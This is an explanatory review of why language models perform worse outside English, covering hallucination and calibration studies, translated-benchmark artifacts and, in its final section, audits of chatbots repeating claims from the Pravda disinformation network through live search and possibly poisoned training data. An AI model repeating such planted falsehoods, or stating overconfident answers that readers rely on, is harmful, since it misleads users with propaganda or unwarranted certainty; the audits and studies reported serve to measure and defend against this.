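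Google and Alibaba could both collect the same public Tamil web pages, so the Tamil web alone does not determine how well a model does in Tamil. Google may have filtered out more machine translation, kept more Tamil text, bought some, made good translations of its own, or tokenized Tamil more efficiently. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations apply without knowing what went into each model.

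### Hallucination with the answer on the page

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) compared five general-purpose models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Each model read a Wikipedia passage and answered a question whose answer appeared word for word in the passage. A hallucination here is content that the passage doesn't support.

To find hallucinations automatically, Thoresen and Smart had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers with plausible errors in facts, dates and numbers. They trained a small classifier on the correct and altered answers to mark each unsupported token. Their benchmark, called MultiWikiQHalluA, gave these percentages of answers with at least one marked token:

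| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The order of the languages was the same for every model. The larger models all did much better than the smallest, but in German the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat both models larger than it.

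Some of the Icelandic figure may come from classifier errors. In tests on altered and correct answers, the classifier was about 90% accurate in Danish and German, but Thoresen and Smart warn that it may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages. Models also split unfamiliar words into more tokens, which gives the classifier more chances to err. If it wrongly marked 1% of tokens at random, it would flag about 10% of correct answers that are 10 tokens long and 18% of those that are 20 tokens long.

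The benchmark also can't show whether a model has learned false facts, because it supplies the facts in a passage. A model trained on a hundred mistranslated pages about Reykjavík could still get full marks by copying from the passage. High rates in Icelandic point to trouble reading or writing the language, which poor training text could contribute to.

### Calibration doesn't follow one pattern

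The decision models became more overconfident outside English, but other models have been underconfident. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in eight families of general-purpose models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used exam questions in 15 languages and reading comprehension questions in 122, all translated by people. The table gives the ECE on the exam questions for five of the families.

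| Model family | English | Other languages, average |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% |

All of the eight families except Olmo3 were better calibrated in English. LLaMA3 was generally underconfident in other languages, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied. Aya, which was designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

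LLaMA3's results for individual languages are harder to explain by scarce or bad text. Its ECE was 8.2% in Yoruba and 25.8% in German. But it answered only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, so its good calibration there mostly reflects low confidence in answers little better than guesses. Its highest ECE was 41.9%, in Chinese, one of the languages with the most text on the web. Its accuracy in Chinese was 23.1%, below chance, which may mean that the test did not parse its Chinese answers properly. Aya was better calibrated in Chinese (17.1%) than in English.

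GPT-4o was also most overconfident in Mandarin in a study of how models express confidence in words. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models almost 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages, prompting them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure". They defined overconfidence as the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this was 11% in English, 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin.

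None of these is a lower-resource language, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to explain Mandarin's position. Differences in how speakers express certainty may matter more. GPT-4o used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42% in English, and earlier linguistic research found that Mandarin speakers also use more expressions of certainty. Japanese speakers hedge more, and 59% of GPT-4o's Japanese answers contained weak wording. Rathi and colleagues used Google Translate for the French, German and Mandarin questions, so translation errors may have caused some of the wrong answers.

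They also measured how people react to such wording. For each of three languages, 45 people who also spoke English saw the beginnings of answers to hard geography questions in both languages. They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Multiplying the Japanese figure by GPT-4o's overconfidence rate gives

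$$0.789 \times 0.149 \approx 0.117$$

or a risk of about 12% that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader relies on it. The English figure is about 7%. Japanese readers also gave less weight to hedges, so the model's more cautious Japanese did not protect them. A model's stated confidence can therefore mislead people more in one language than another even if its underlying accuracy is similar.

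### Other explanations for the gaps

Models are probably less accurate in languages where a larger share of the web text is machine-translated. This could be true even if machine translation were harmless, because these languages also tend to differ from English in other ways that affect a model.

Languages other than English usually have less training text. Zhou and colleagues found that LLaMA3's confidence was more accurate in languages with more pages in Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 in magnitude. But languages with a small share of Common Crawl often have a large share of machine-translated text, and the correlation can't separate the two effects. Qwen3's developers trained it on text in 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5, and the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between English and other languages shrank from 5.5 to 1.6 points. They also doubled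 the total amount of training text, from 18 to 36 trillion tokens, and made other changes, so wider language coverage may not explain all of the improvement.

Tokenization makes the shortage worse. If a model splits the average Icelandic word into twice as many tokens as an English one, a billion tokens of Icelandic contain half as many words.

A language's distance from English seems to affect accuracy separately from the amount of text available in it. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) tested models on open-ended questions that people had translated from English. Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% correctly in English, 27% in French, 26% in Polish and 17% in Russian. Russian has much more web text than Polish, so scarcity can't explain its lower score. Its alphabet might, because names written in Cyrillic are harder for a model to connect with their English spellings. On another set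 of questions, however, the model scored 19% in both Polish and Russian.

Later training may explain some of the problem with confidence. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers normally measure its confidence at the last one. Zhou and colleagues also measured it at earlier layers. In English, calibration kept improving up to the last layer, but in most other languages it peaked a few layers earlier. They think training centred on English shapes the final layers at the expense of other languages. If they are right, a model's earlier layers can give a better estimate of its accuracy in Swahili than its output does, and cleaning its Swahili training text might not help much.

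A model trained on a fact in English may also fail to produce it in another language. *CCL-XCoT* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained two models on English questions and answers about Singaporean culture, then asked them 500 questions on the subject in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Language experts accepted an answer only if it was complete and free of factual errors. They accepted Gemma 7B's answers to 1% of the questions in Tamil and 16% in Malay. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 2% and 18%.

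When Zheng and colleagues trained the models to reason and answer in English before replying in the other language, the Tamil scores rose to 38% and 43%, so the models already contained much of the knowledge that had seemed missing. Either bad Tamil pages or too few Tamil pages might have weakened the connection between the languages.

Skills seem to transfer between languages more easily than facts do. When Du and colleagues added English maths questions to the training of a Qwen3.8 model, its accuracy on Tamil maths questions rose from 55.7% to 84.3%, although it had not been trained on any Tamil ones. But training in English to judge whether a passage was relevant to a query lowered the Tamil score on that task from 93.7% to 67.0%.

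### Data that would separate the causes

Developers could provide the most useful information by publishing, for each language, how many tokens they trained on, how many of those were machine-translated and how many words the tokens represent. The contrast between Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 in Tamil would then be much more informative. Machine translation would be a serious possible explanation if the two models had been trained on similar amounts of Tamil with very different shares of translated text, but not if Gemma had been trained on ten times as much Tamil.

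Even with such figures added, Du and colleagues' results would cover only 13 languages, which would make it hard to separate at least half a dozen influences that vary together. Comparing facts within one language avoids much of this difficulty, because the amount of text, the tokenizer and the distance from English stay the same. Researchers could search a public training corpus for facts that are mistranslated on Tamil pages, then find other facts that appear equally often but are translated correctly. They could then ask a model already trained on that corpus about both sets of facts, in Tamil and in English.

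Wrong answers would help show whether a model had learned an error from translated pages. A model that hasn't learned when a hospital opened should give various years with low confidence, whereas one that learned the wrong year from 30 copies of a bad translation should give that year with high confidence. If it gave that year in Tamil and the right one in English, the Tamil pages would be a likely source of the error.

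Limited evidence suggests that many errors in lower-resource languages come from a lack of knowledge. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four models about capitals, countries and official languages in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German, but named other places in Hindi and Bengali. Across the tests, the models' accuracy fell sharply in the lower-resource languages, while methods for detecting wrong answers lost much less of their accuracy. Two of the three methods check whether a model's answers change when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and the third checks the model's internal activity for signs of error.

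If the models had firmly learned false answers, those answers should have been stable and hard to detect. But the questions weren't chosen to include facts that web pages mistranslate, and a few learned falsehoods would not show up in the average.

### What translated tests hide

Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is. Human translators or native writers produced most of Du and colleagues' non-English questions, but language models translated 21% of them. Accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English on the human-produced questions, but only 0.6 points lower on those translated by language models.

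The two groups contained different tasks and languages, so Du and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with questions from Belebele, a reading comprehension test, and XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. All 25 models answered the same questions in English, in each test's own human translation and in a new translation by a language model.

| Test | English | Human translation | Language-model translation |
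|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, average | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| Belebele, Hindi | 98.8% | 90.2% | 97.6% |
| XNLI, average | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

The models scored higher on the version translated by a language model in all 23 pairings of test and language, and in 12 of them the difference was too large for the choice of questions to explain. On Belebele, the average loss shrank by three-quarters. In most cases, the models also looked less overconfident on the new translations.

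Du and colleagues think that language-model translations stay closer to the English original and are easier for the models than human-written text. Questions written by Tamil speakers won't have that advantage, so a test translated by a language model would understate the problems real users face. It could also favour models trained on translationese and so hide harm from machine-translated training text. Alternatively, some human translations may contain mistakes that make a question unanswerable, in which case the language-model version measures the models more fairly. The experiment used only one translating model and up to 100 questions per language, and its results don't show which explanation is right.

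Mixing translation methods can change which language appears worse. Accuracy on safety tasks fell by 15 points in Swahili and 5 in Tamil, but people had translated the Swahili questions about toxic language, while a language model had translated the Tamil ones.

Poor translation can make a model look more ignorant than it is. Datta and colleagues found that some translation systems turned Future Shop, the name of a company, into the Hindi for "shop of the future". They chose GPT-4o-mini to translate because it handled names better, and people who knew the languages still judged only 80% to 96% of its translations correct, depending on the language and subject. Most of the faults were spelling variants, but these matter when a program marks answers by exact match. The study's automatic marking agreed with human judgment in more than 95% of English cases and 88% of the others. Translation and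 marking errors may therefore account for a few points of the apparent loss in Bengali.

### The Pravda network

The best-known claim that translated falsehoods are corrupting chatbots concerns Pravda, a network of websites. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, describes several hundred news portals that repost pro-Kremlin content in languages across Europe, Africa and Asia. In *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU*, the European Digital Media Observatory noted that the network was heavily automated but judged its impact at the time to be minimal. Given its automation and the number of languages it publishes in, the network probably relies heavily on machine translation.

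In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported an audit of ten chatbots in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The chatbots repeated false claims from the Moscow-based network 33% of the time. They debunked the claims in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Sadeghi and Blachez estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and argued that it aimed to influence chatbots more than human readers.

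Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a much lower figure a month later. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure questions meant to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own test included five of NewsGuard's questions, three about widely debunked claims, and five narrow questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. All 34 citations of Pravda came in answers to the narrow questions. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda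 because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between 33% and 5%. Data voids and manipulation may not be rival explanations, since a propagandist can invent a story precisely because no reliable outlet will have covered it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial, and an article in Ridl, an online journal on Russian affairs, argues that their findings are compatible with NewsGuard's.

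Two follow-ups from 2026 fit this view. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that had little or no mainstream coverage. The models repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of their answers (128 each). Many of these answers included a warning, so the figures aren't comparable with the 5%. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34% (28% and 48% of the answers that repeated the claim).

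The British think tank Demos tested how five models responded to claims from a different source, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

These results mainly concern live search. A chatbot with live search looks up web pages after the user asks a question and adds their text to the prompt, so the pages can change the answer without changing the model. GDI's clearest example must involve live search, because it concerns a Russian claim from July 2026 to have captured the village of Volnoye. Asked the same question about it eight times, Mistral sometimes presented the capture as fact and once said there was no evidence for it. A false page in pretraining data can instead alter the model itself and affect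 answers long after the page is gone.

A developer can block a site from live search, but the model may still agree with false claims. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers that drew on results from those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before, but the sample was too small to show whether excluding the sites helped.

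Pravda articles may also have entered pretraining data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as sources, so its claims could have reached models indirectly through Wikipedia. But neither a Wikipedia link nor a chatbot's citation of a current page shows that a model learned a claim during pretraining. To test this, researchers would have to turn search off, ask the model about claims that appeared before its training data ended, and compare its answers with those of a model trained on the same corpus without the network's pages.

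Alyukov and colleagues also asked all their questions in English. Data voids should be more common in languages with few news sites, where a translated Pravda article may be the only page on its subject. A chatbot asked the same question in one of these languages might therefore repeat the claim more often than the 5% they found, even if its pretraining data contained no Pravda articles.
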